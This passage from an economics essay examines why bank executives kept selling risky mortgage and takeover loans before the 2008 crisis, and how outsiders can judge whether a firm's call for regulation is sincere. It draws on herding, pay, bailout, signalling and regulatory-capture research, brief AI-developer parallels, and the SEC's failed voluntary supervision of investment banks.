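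The example assumes that investors take each decision for an honest opinion. If they suspected copying, they would learn less from each decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that Scharfstein and Stein did not need to assume that able managers share the same information, because managers in the model will generally herd even if they don't. In a later model, from *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own judgment more and a failure hurts them less. If so, the heads of the largest banks should have found it easiest to hold back, but Prince, who ran one of them, thought he could not.

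Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, applied this reasoning to the boom while it was under way. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), he argued that investment managers whose pay depends on beating their peers have reason to take risks of rare but severe losses that their investors cannot see. He added that they also have reason to take the same risks as their peers, to avoid falling behind.

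This explanation shows what managers had reason to do, but not how much of the lending happened for that reason. It fits private doubts better than public warnings, because an executive who has warned the public and then loses money with everyone else cannot claim that nobody saw it coming. That may be one reason most of the executives' warnings went only to colleagues and officials.

### Pay

An executive may also keep selling because he collects his pay before the losses arrive. If a bank pays a bonus on this year's profit and the loans fail three years later, the executive keeps the bonus. After the crash, the American and many European governments regulated pay at banks that had taken public money. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) point out that these governments were assuming pay had encouraged excessive risk-taking.

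Sceptics replied that the heads of the failed banks had lost fortunes. James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers each lost more than $900 million on paper between the share-price peak of early 2007 and his firm's collapse. The sceptics asked why anyone would knowingly run such a risk with his own money.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, answered by counting what the executives had already taken out. They used the official filings of the five top executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008, and stated everything in 2009 dollars:

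| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what remained after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Gain over the whole period | $664 million | $413 million |

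Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money, but both teams of executives made large net gains. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses, although the record profits they were based on had largely vanished. Both banks made executives wait about five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay. But these executives had served for so long that they could sell shares from an older award each year, and they sold some in every year of the period. They therefore always had a reason to care about the current share price.

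Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked at many more banks over a shorter time. They compared the pay and shareholdings of chief executives at 95 American banks at the end of 2006 with each bank's results in the crisis. Banks whose chiefs had more of their own money at stake did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if bad incentives caused the losses. A one-standard-deviation rise in the dollar value of a chief's incentives went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Larger cash bonuses and stock options made no clear difference.

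Fahlenbrach and Stulz also checked whether the chief executives had avoided losses on their own shares. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares in 2007 and 2008, and the researchers looked for contracts that would have protected them against a fall in the share price but found none. The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million.

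The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Bebchuk and colleagues measure executives' gains and losses from 2000, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz start near the peak. An executive can lose $900 million from the peak and still be far richer than he was in 2000. Both studies also conclude that the executives did not expect a collapse, because otherwise they would have sold all the shares they could in 2007. Bebchuk and colleagues concede that they have not shown that pay changed anyone's decisions. They argue that the pay plans rewarded executives for accepting a greater chance of disaster at some unknown date. This argument does not require executives to have foreseen 2008.

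Pay is thus a plausible reason for an executive to take a risk he thinks is real but distant, but a poor one for taking a risk he thinks is about to destroy his bank. The larger study examines whether executives' interests matched those of shareholders. This leaves open the possibility that shareholders also wanted more risk than was good for lenders or taxpayers, as they may when a bank runs mostly on borrowed money.

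### Expected rescue

Economists call this moral hazard: people take more risk when they expect others to bear part of the loss. The usual example is a single bank so large that no government would let it fail. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) shows that the problem can arise among banks of any size if enough of them take the same risk.

They argue that a central bank can help troubled banks by cutting interest rates, but the cut affects the whole economy. It keeps poor projects going and encourages the risky borrowing that leads to the next crisis. Much of this harm occurs whether the central bank saves one bank or a hundred, so they conclude that a rescue is worthwhile only if many banks are in trouble.

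A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how this affects a bank's choice. There are ten banks. A safe bank earns 2 whatever happens. A risky bank earns 3 in good times, and in a crash it earns 3 if the central bank rescues it and nothing otherwise. The chance of a crash is one half. A rescue costs the economy 5, and each bank saved is worth 1, so the central bank acts only if more than five banks are in trouble.

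If the other nine banks are safe, a risky bank can expect no help. It earns 1.5 on average and would do better to be safe. If the other nine are risky, the central bank will have to help, and the tenth bank earns 3 by being risky too. Each bank therefore does best by matching the others. In the restraint game, by contrast, a firm does better by racing even when its rival holds back.

In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks choose to fail at the same time, whereas ordinary financial theory predicts that a firm will try to do well when others do badly. Breaking up large banks, as is commonly advised, achieves nothing in the model, because a hundred small banks with the same exposure will force the same rescue. Farhi and Tirole's remedy is a limit on short-term debt, aimed at the banks the authorities would be most tempted to save.

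The rescue did come, and by March 2009 the Federal Reserve's balance sheet had tripled to $2.7 trillion. Banks had also taken on very similar risks beforehand, as the model predicts. But a rescue in 2008 does not prove that bankers were counting on one in 2005, and Farhi and Tirole did not test their theory against what bankers expected. They quote Prince's line about dancing to illustrate that it can be unwise to play safe while everyone else gambles, though Prince himself blamed competition.

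Bear Stearns survived only as part of JPMorgan Chase, which paid about a quarter of what the shares had been worth in January 2000, and Lehman's shareholders got nothing. Anyone at those firms who had relied on the government to protect their own shares was wrong. But executives may have kept their shares because they expected help, so their losses do not rule out the expectation of a rescue as an explanation.

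### What insiders did with their own money

Perhaps most people in the mortgage business did not see the crash coming. Emails are a poor guide to what they believed, because lawyers and investigators pick out the damning ones. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) instead examines the decisions mortgage professionals made about their own homes, on which their employers' incentives should have had little influence.

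They drew 400 people from the registration list for the American Securitization Forum's conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were middle managers, such as vice-presidents and managing directors who traded or priced mortgage bonds. For comparison, they chose 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law, matched to the mortgage group by age and place of work. They then used public records to trace each person's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

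Mortgage insiders who knew that a crash was near should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. They did neither. In each year from 2004 to 2006 they were less likely than the analysts to sell a home without replacing it. They were more likely to buy a second home or trade up to a more expensive one. The table gives the number of such purchases for every 100 homeowners:

| Year | Securitisation staff | Company analysts | Lawyers |
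|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The clearest result is the gap between the securitisation staff and the analysts in 2005. It grew to 6.8 purchases per 100 homeowners after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and homes already owned, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps in 2004 and 2006 were too small to rule out chance. The 2005 gap was larger still in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York, but that result is based on only 52 people.

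The purchases turned out badly. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's trading with keeping the homes they owned in 2000. On this measure, the securitisation staff did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. People who issued mortgage bonds did 6 points worse than people who bought them, the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers knew something the buyers did not.

The securitisation staff's home purchases suggest that they did not expect a crash, even though they had large bonuses to spend. Their average income rose by more than a third between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. Someone who expected a crash would also have expected the bonuses to stop and bought a cheaper home relative to income, which the securitisation staff did not do. They also did not leave more of the risk to their lenders, since the typical buyer in every group borrowed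 about 80% of the price. In 2007 and 2008 they sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, and those who had lost their jobs were the most likely to sell.

The study is good evidence that the average middle manager did not expect house prices to collapse across the country. This counts heavily against the popular story that Wall Street knew what was coming and sold the bonds to buyers who did not. The study is much weaker evidence about what managers thought of subprime loans. A trader who thought those loans were terrible could still buy a beach house if he believed that house prices in general would hold up. Cheng and colleagues also could not see the managers' other investments, although betting against house prices was difficult at the time. And the average may not reflect the views of some senior executives, such as Kerry Killinger of Washington Mutual, who was writing about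 a bubble in March 2005.

The study is also limited because it tested only whether insiders thought a crash was likely and close. Someone who put the chance at one in ten might sensibly warn colleagues about it and still buy a second home.

### Collective denial

If the insiders were wrong, they may have made an honest mistake that anyone with the same facts could have made, or they may have avoided facts they did not want to face. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models the second possibility, with people who see the same bad news and decide, in effect, whether to accept it.

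The people in the model are working on a joint project. Each one's eventual payoff is

θ × [αe + (1 − α)E]

where θ is the value of the project, e is 1 if the person carries on and 0 if he stops, E is the share of his colleagues who carry on, and α is the weight of his own decision. People also feel hope or dread while they wait for the result. Somebody who ignores bad news can enjoy some hope in the meantime, but he may carry on with a project that he should have dropped.

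Suppose the news is bad, so that θ is −2, and let α be one half. A realist who stops gets a payoff of 0 if everyone else also faces the news and stops, but he loses 1 if they carry on. In that case, admitting the truth means living with the prospect of a loss he cannot prevent, so denial becomes more attractive. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial spreads when one person's denial harms the others, but if it helps them, they have less to dread and find it easier to be realistic.

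Two extensions are relevant to banks. When managers' decisions affect staff more than staff's decisions affect managers, staff tend to adopt their managers' beliefs. In a market, investors who already hold a lot of an asset must recognise a large loss as soon as they accept bad news about it. The more others keep buying, the further the price eventually falls and the larger that loss becomes, so these investors may all prefer to keep believing in the asset.

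Bénabou argues that the model fits the crisis better than explanations that rely on people copying better-informed rivals (reputational herding) or passing losses to others, because so many insiders lost their own money. He cites experiments in which people told about their rank on an IQ test adjusted their opinions too little when the news was bad, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The evidence on whole firms is weaker. When he wrote, it consisted of case studies and official inquiries, and nobody had formally tested the idea on a company or a market.

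The home purchases do not settle the matter either. Bénabou treats them as support for his view, but Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish between possible causes of unawareness. They allow that even someone who weighed all the information rationally might have missed the bubble.

Other research that Bénabou cites may come closest to explaining how a firm could warn about a product and keep selling it. Analysts at the banks understood fairly well how mortgage bonds would perform if house prices fell, but they assigned a very low probability to a fall, even after prices had begun to drop nationwide. Mozilo's "flying blind" email about option ARMs was also conditional, and a person can sincerely give a conditional warning without expecting the condition to be met.

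### Who could have meant the warning?

Competition is the explanation most compatible with sincere warnings. It gives a firm a reason to keep selling and also a reason to want a rule, as long as the rule covers its rivals. Pressure from staff and investors has the same effect, because under a general rule restless bankers have no better firm to move to and a cautious chief executive doesn't look worse than competitors. Prince's account of the takeover loans closely fits this explanation.

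An executive may also believe a product is dangerous and still sell it because he expects to get his bonus, or the government's help, before the danger arrives. But he then has little reason to ask for a rule that would reduce the bonus or make that help unnecessary, so these motives explain a private warning better than a call for regulation. Mozilo seems to have believed what he wrote, since he suggested that Countrywide sell its new option ARMs.

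Mistaken optimism and denial can explain only a firm that did not believe its own warning, or that thought the warning applied only to other firms' loans. The mortgage insurers MGIC and Radian may be an example. Competition can explain why they asked regulators to restrain piggyback loans, but it did not force them to keep their stakes in C-BASS, which invested in subprime mortgages. Either they could not find a buyer at a price they would accept, or they thought C-BASS had chosen its loans better than the rest of the market.

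## What does a call for regulation tell an outsider?

An outsider cannot see why a firm asks for regulation. Competitive pressure would explain Prince's request, but he could also have made it to have an excuse for later losses, or to get a rule that hurt other banks more than his own. How much an outsider can learn from the request therefore depends on which other firms would make it, and why.

### When talk is cheap

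Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without any direct loss, whether or not it is true. It can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who doesn't know it but makes a decision that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only a range in which the fact lies. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can tell the whole truth, while one who wants the opposite can tell the receiver nothing useful.

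An example with invented numbers shows why the firm's message has to be vague. A product's danger is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 100, and only the firm knows the level. The regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the product is dangerous, while the firm wants one 10 points looser. If the regulator trusted the firm's figure, the firm would understate the danger by 10. If the regulator added the 10 back, the firm would understate it by 20, so the regulator can't believe any exact figure the firm gives.

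The firm can, however, credibly report whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator assumes the middle of the reported range, so it sets the rule at 35 if the firm says "below" and 85 if it says "above". A firm that knows the danger is 80 would like a rule of 70, and 85 is much closer to that than 35, so it tells the truth. With a 10-point difference between what the two sides want, the firm can convey at most two ranges. With a 2-point difference it could convey five, and with a difference of 25 or more it could convey nothing about the danger.

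On this reasoning, a firm that says the danger is high even though it wants weaker rules than the public does deserves some belief, and more than a firm that gains by seeming dangerous. The theory also predicts that such statements will be vague, as many are. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as Crawford and Sobel had predicted, but still more than the theory allows. Companies with professional lobbyists may be less candid than the people in these experiments.

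A firm that asks for a law when the legislature is ready to pass one risks having to obey it. The same request carries almost no risk when no law is in prospect.

### When an act is costly

A costly signal is an act that is easier for a sincere firm than for an insincere one, so it helps outsiders tell the two apart. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which deals with employers who cannot tell how good an applicant is.

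In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 he would get without it. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer can use it to identify them, even though it has taught them nothing useful.

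The employer in Spence's model can learn from workers' education only because it takes one group more effort than the other. If it took both the same effort, they would make the same choice. Similarly, giving $10 million to safety research doesn't distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one of the same size, which could spend the money just as easily. But a company that lets an outside inspector halt its sales gives up little if it already meant to be careful, and a great deal if it did not. A bigger sacrifice is not always more informative. Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates Spence's two groups, and raising it within that range only wastes more of the productive workers' effort.

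CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and distinguishes signals by when the sender bears the cost. A firm or government can bear it at the start, as when it builds testing facilities, or over time, as when it submits to continuing verification. It can also bear the cost at the start and recover some of it later. Or it can "tie its hands" with a public commitment, which is costly only if somebody would punish the sender for breaking it.

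### Other reasons to ask for rules

The most respectable reason for a firm to call for regulation is that it wants all firms restrained, including itself, since a firm caught in a race can gain from a limit that binds everyone. But firms that don't want to be restrained may call for regulation in the same words.

A rule may cost a firm's rivals more than it costs the firm. Suppose small companies make a product for $10 and sell it at that price, while a large company makes it for $8. A new safety rule adds $3 per unit to the small companies' costs but only $1 to the large company's, because the large company can spread the paperwork over more sales. If customers keep buying, the price rises to $13 and the large company's profit on each sale doubles from $2 to $4. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that, in general, a firm gains if the rule raises the price by more than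 it raises the firm's own average cost. Unlike in a price war, the firm doesn't have to take early losses, and it can profit even if no rival goes out of business. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) uses similar reasoning to explain that some companies lobby for climate rules that raise their own costs because the rules move customers towards the firms that can adapt most cheaply.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Economists now call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules are shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Stigler thought industries mostly wanted the government to keep out new competitors. He noted that the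 Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

Industries also ask for rules against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler compared the states and found that limits were higher where farms had more trucks, where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore less of a threat, and where more highways had good surfaces. These factors together explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The mortgage insurers' campaign against piggyback loans was a similar request. But the result for road surfaces suggests that damage to the roads mattered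 too, and a rule that suits one industry may also protect the public.

Stigler's general claim is too strong. An otherwise appreciative essay in ProMarket, written fifty years later, lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Capture does not always favor the largest firms either. In Stigler's figures for oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can make people safer and still weaken competition. Peltzman's examples include the financial reforms of 2010, whose compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

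Self-interested firms often have sincere allies. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, named this pattern after two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they had the Sunday trade to themselves. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in cutting their costs. An outsider therefore can't infer one supporter's motives from another's. A single company may also employ both kinds of supporter, with safety staff who want a rule for its own sake and executives who see that it would hurt a competitor.

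A firm may also accept a mild limit to avoid a strict one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In an invented example, a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers, but campaigning for it would cost them 4, so they would gain 6. If the firms voluntarily cut pollution by an amount worth 7 to consumers, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost. Consumers end up with 7 instead of 6, while the firms avoid the full law and the expense of fighting it. This is why Maxwell and colleagues conclude that pre-empting a law can leave both sides better off. They assume, however, that a firm cannot undo its voluntary measure. If it can, consumers may drop their campaign and then lose the 7 as well.

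The evidence for this motive is fairly good. In the 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues report that American factories cut their releases of 17 unregulated toxic chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers used to measure the threat of a law. They also quote a 1995 newspaper report that six of Wall Street's largest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales to head off legal restrictions. A call for a weak law can serve the same purpose as a voluntary measure. For example, the national mortgage bills that subprime lenders supported in 2003 and 2005 would have replaced stricter state laws.

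Researchers disagree about whether voluntary measures weaken demand for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found in experiments that modest environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict rules, especially when every company in an industry took part. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested real company pledges on more than 2,800 Americans. Coca-Cola's promises about plastic waste had no clear effect on support for bottle-deposit laws, and Walmart's efforts to protect bees raised support for insecticide rules by about 3 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide programs and found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than 2 points among people who understood which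 companies were taking part. The public is probably harder to pacify than companies hope, but Kim and colleagues did not test officials, and a company may be able to win over a few officials without changing public opinion.

Two further motives do not depend on a change in the law. One is that a firm that asks for rules and does not get them can later say that the government failed to act. Asking does the firm no harm at the time and helps it only after a disaster. This is a doubtful explanation of Prince's request, because he made it at a private dinner and might never have been able to prove that he had, though he did rely on it before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010.

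A warning can also advertise the product. A company that says its technology is powerful enough to need government control is also telling investors and customers that the technology is powerful. Mortgage lenders could not benefit this way, since a borrower gains nothing from a "toxic" loan, but the motive to advertise matters for AI developers because they sell capability.

A firm can have several of these motives at once. A chief executive may honestly want the whole industry to slow down and also see that the rule would burden a smaller rival, and that supporting it would please the safety staff and look good at a later inquiry. There may be no answer to which motive is the real one, so it is more useful to ask whether the firm would accept a binding limit on itself.

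### How far the words should change anyone's mind

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 firms would accept binding limits on themselves and the other 100 would not. Of the firms that would accept limits, 90% call for regulation. For the reasons just described, 60% of the others do too. Among the firms that call for regulation, half of those that would accept limits also take a step that could hurt their business, such as giving outside inspectors the power to delay a product. Only a tenth of the others do.

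| What the outsider sees | Firms that would accept limits | Firms that would not | Chance that the firm would accept limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A call for regulation | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| A call and a costly step | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| A call without a costly step | 45 | 54 | 45% |
| No call | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The call raises the chance that a firm is sincere only from 50% to 60%, because so many insincere firms make it too. The costly step then raises it to about 88%. On these figures, an outsider learns more when a firm does not call for regulation than when it does, because a firm that stays silent is probably unwilling to accept regulation. A firm that calls for regulation but takes no costly step is only slightly less likely to be sincere than a firm the outsider knows nothing about, since half of the sincere firms take no such step either.

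The result depends on how differently sincere and insincere firms behave. If calling for rules became so fashionable that 90% of insincere firms did it, the same share as sincere firms, an outsider would learn nothing from a call. The calculation also treats the costly step as separate evidence. If a firm takes the step only to make its public call look better, and gives up little by doing so, the 88% figure is too high.

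### What lenders' lobbying shows

It is useful to compare a company's public statements with its lobbying, because the company spends money on lobbying and expects a return. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) tested whether mortgage lenders that lobbied before the crash behaved differently from those that did not.

American law requires companies to report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on. Igan and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund searched these reports for bills on mortgage lending and securitisation. They matched about 250 lobbying companies to records from almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas, which covered roughly 90% of American mortgage lending. The matched companies spent about half a billion dollars lobbying on these subjects between 1999 and 2006.

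The lenders that lobbied made riskier loans. Their average loan-to-income ratio was higher by 0.15, or about 8% of the overall average of 1.97. For a borrower earning $50,000, that is an extra $7,500 of debt. The comparison adjusts for the lender's size, the borrowers' incomes and local conditions in each year. Lenders that spent more on lobbying also expanded faster, and the share of their loans that they sold to investors grew faster.

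Their loans appear to have done worse later, judging by the areas where they grew. In metropolitan areas where the lobbying lenders' market share had grown one standard deviation faster, the share of borrowers behind on their payments in 2008 was almost 1.5 percentage points higher. Igan and colleagues also estimate that lobbying made a lender 7% more likely to receive government rescue money, which fewer than 1% of all lenders received.

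Igan and colleagues tested whether lobbying was simply a habit of aggressive companies by looking at lenders that lobbied on other financial subjects, such as money laundering. These lenders did not make larger loans relative to income, and the areas where they expanded did not have more late payments. The researchers also found that after states passed laws against predatory lending, lenders that lobbied heavily cut their loan-to-income ratios more than others did, which suggests that they had been lending closer to the limits the laws imposed.

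These findings don't prove that lobbying caused risky lending. As Igan and colleagues acknowledge, the riskiest lenders had the most to lose from tighter rules and may have lobbied for that reason. The study also can't establish what the lenders believed. Some may have sincerely thought their loans were safe and wanted to tell Congress so. That explanation is less likely because the gap in loan size widened from 2005 to 2007, when trouble in the housing market was becoming visible, and because optimists would presumably have kept more of their loans. Other lenders may have wanted quick profits or favorable treatment from officials. Igan and colleagues found it extremely difficult to tell these motives apart.

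The reports give the subject and the amount, but not necessarily the side the company took, which matters for judging a call for regulation. The study would have counted a lender that lobbied for strict rules the same way as one that lobbied against them. Most lenders probably lobbied against them, but that conclusion relies on other evidence. Igan and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation into political spending by Ameriquest and Countrywide, which had sought to defeat laws against predatory lending. They also report that Citigroup lobbied intensively against a 2001 predatory-lending bill and spent $3 million on this and related issues in the first half of 2002. Five years later, Prince asked officials to restrain the banks' takeover loans.

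### Five checks

An outsider cannot read an executive's mind, but can check several things that sincere and insincere firms are likely to do differently.

- **Is the request specific?** Almost any firm can support "sensible rules". A firm that names a product, a limit and a penalty gives legislators something to adopt and critics something to hold it to.
- **Would the rule bind the firm that asks for it?** A limit that the firm already meets, or that falls mainly on competitors, may be a good rule, but supporting it is no sacrifice.
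- **Does the firm's private lobbying match its public position?** This includes lobbying by trade associations, which can oppose a rule on behalf of members that praise it in public.
- **Has the firm paid any cost before a law exists?** The cost should be one that an insincere firm would find harder to bear.
- **Does the firm support the actual bill?** Supporting regulation in principle is easy until somebody writes down the terms. A firm can fairly object to a badly drafted bill, but one that objects to every bill probably does not want a law.

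Vormedal and Meckling (2023) describe in *How foes become allies* how companies may move from opposing climate rules to supporting them over several rounds of lawmaking. A company's past opposition therefore does not prove that its new position is insincere.

The three main requests made before the crash give mixed results:

| Check | Charles Prince, 2007 | Mortgage insurers, 2006 | Subprime lenders' lobby, 2003 and 2005 |
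|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Only in part: tighter terms on takeover loans | Yes: named loans, ratios and penalties | Yes: a full bill |
| Binds the asker | Yes | Hardly: it bound the banks | Yes, but it would have removed stricter state laws |
| Lobbying matches | Unclear for takeover loans | Yes, in letters and Senate testimony | Yes |
| Cost paid beforehand | None known | None known | None known |
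| Supports an actual measure | He named none | Yes, and wanted it stronger | Yes, though consumer groups wanted a stronger one |

The lenders' lobby does well on several of these checks, although its bill would have weakened regulation in some states. The checks can establish that a firm means what it says, but somebody still has to read the bill to see what it would do. The insurers were asking for limits on other companies, which is little evidence of whether they would accept limits themselves, but regulators would have done well to listen to them about piggyback loans.

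### Refusing to act alone

One objection to the check on costs is that a firm, like the two banks in the restraint game, may sincerely want a rule and still refuse to stop alone. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) notes that even well-intentioned AI companies may be unable to afford better practices when others do not adopt them.

This reply gives a good reason for a firm to keep selling, but it does not explain why the firm's lobbyists would oppose the rule it has asked for. A firm can publish its test results, admit inspectors or support a bill without leaving the market. Some of these steps help competitors, for instance by revealing technical secrets, but many harm the firm far less than stopping sales would.

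A firm can also promise to hold back only if its rivals verifiably do the same. This carries little risk for a firm that wants joint restraint, because it never has to stop alone. An insincere firm would lose the profits of racing if its rivals accepted, but it can safely make the same promise if it is confident that they will refuse or that nobody can verify what they do. Outsiders can therefore learn something from this promise only when the rivals might agree and there is some way to check that they have complied.

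## What happened when banks got the oversight they had asked for?

If a firm sincerely wants a rule and cannot afford to act without one, granting the rule should solve the problem. Five episodes from American banking test this. Firms had asked for the oversight in only some of them, and the overseers' power varied considerably.

| Episode | What firms asked for or accepted | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|
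| Supervision of investment banks, 2004 to 2008 | Five banks volunteered | The banks' own consent |
| Resident examiners at Citigroup | Citigroup accepted them as part of owning a national bank | Banking law, which covered only part of the group |
| Mortgage guidance, 2006 and 2007 | Mortgage insurers wanted it strict, and many lenders wanted it looser | Pressure from examiners, on banks only |
| Leveraged lending guidance, 2013 | It came close to what Charles Prince had suggested in 2007 | Pressure from examiners, on banks only |
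| Unconfirmed derivative trades, from 2005 | Fourteen dealers promised to meet published targets | Joint pressure from the dealers' supervisors |

### The investment banks' voluntary supervisor

In the early 2000s, a European Union directive required the large American investment banks to show that an American regulator supervised the whole group, including the parent company. Otherwise they might have to hold more capital in Europe or set up a separate holding company there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but not the parents. In May 2008, SEC chairman Christopher Cox pointed out that no law required an investment bank's parent company even to calculate the group's capital.

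In 2004 the SEC offered the banks the Consolidated Supervised Entities program. A bank that accepted supervision of its whole group satisfied European regulators and could use mathematical models to calculate its broker-dealer's capital requirement, a method more favorable to the bank than the standard formula. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

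The SEC gained formal powers to inspect the parent company's books and demand regular reports. Each group had to keep capital worth at least 10% of its assets, weighted by risk, and enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a year without unsecured loans. But the SEC could not make a bank join the program or stay in it. It also had only about 25 people to supervise the banks, with a team of three monitoring each one.

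After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the SEC's inspector general audited the program at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reported that Bear Stearns, by its own figures, had met the capital and liquidity requirements the whole time, including in its last week.

Because the program had no separate limit on the simple ratio of assets to capital, a bank could meet the minimum capital ratio while holding about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital. At that level, a 3% fall in the value of the assets wipes out nearly all the capital. The rules counted assets that looked safe, such as top-rated mortgage bonds, at only a fraction of their value. For example, a hypothetical bank with $330 billion of assets and an average weight of 30% would have $99 billion of weighted assets. With $10 billion of capital, its capital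 ratio would be 10.1%, just above the minimum.

The earlier limit of 15 to 1 that critics sometimes say the SEC had replaced applied to the debts of the broker-dealer rather than the whole group, so the two ratios are not comparable. A broker-dealer could also choose a different test instead.

The liquidity rule failed in another way. It allowed for the loss of unsecured loans but assumed that lenders would always lend against good collateral. In March 2008 they stopped. Bear Stearns had about $21 billion in cash and liquid securities at the start of the month, four times what the SEC required, but needed rescuing within two weeks. Its managers had seen the weakness earlier. Since November 2006 they had been arranging firm commitments from lenders and testing whether the bank could survive a 60-day squeeze, a more realistic test than the SEC's.

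Before Bear Stearns joined the oversight program, SEC staff knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and exceeded the bank's own limits. They also knew that it had too few risk managers, that some lacked expertise in mortgage bonds, and that they worked uncomfortably close to the traders. The staff did not make the bank reduce its holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had admitted four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before its inspectors had finished checking them.

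Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the audit, found no sign that the staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008. They behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while the ratio stayed above 10%. Yet under the international standards on which the program was modelled, supervisors were supposed to act before a bank's ratio fell to the minimum. The inspector general said the audit did not establish that poor supervision had caused the collapse.

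By the time of the Senate Banking Committee's *Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (2008) hearing on 23 September, none of the five banks remained in the program as an independent investment bank. Two had failed, a commercial bank was taking over a third, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox told the senators that the program had been flawed because it was voluntary and copied the capital and liquidity standards of ordinary banks. Three days later he announced that it was ending. The SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". Cox reasoned that banks could withdraw whenever they liked, which weakened the SEC's authority over them.

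Cox was right that the SEC needed a law behind it, but this is only part of the explanation. A bank that withdrew would have lost its favorable capital treatment and faced the European problem again, so the SEC had more bargaining power than Cox implied. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the SEC could have required more capital and stopped risky practices at these banks, but did not. Bear Stearns would also still have been judged sound under a compulsory program with the same standards.

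### The examiners inside Citigroup

Supervision was compulsory at Citibank, Citigroup's main bank. From 2005, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had an average of about 50 examiners on site, according to its account for the Commission (OCC 2010). They could also call on 40 economists and mathematicians to test the bank's risk models. An examiner who found a serious weakness reported it to the directors as a "matter requiring attention". If the bank did not fix it, the OCC could take formal action.

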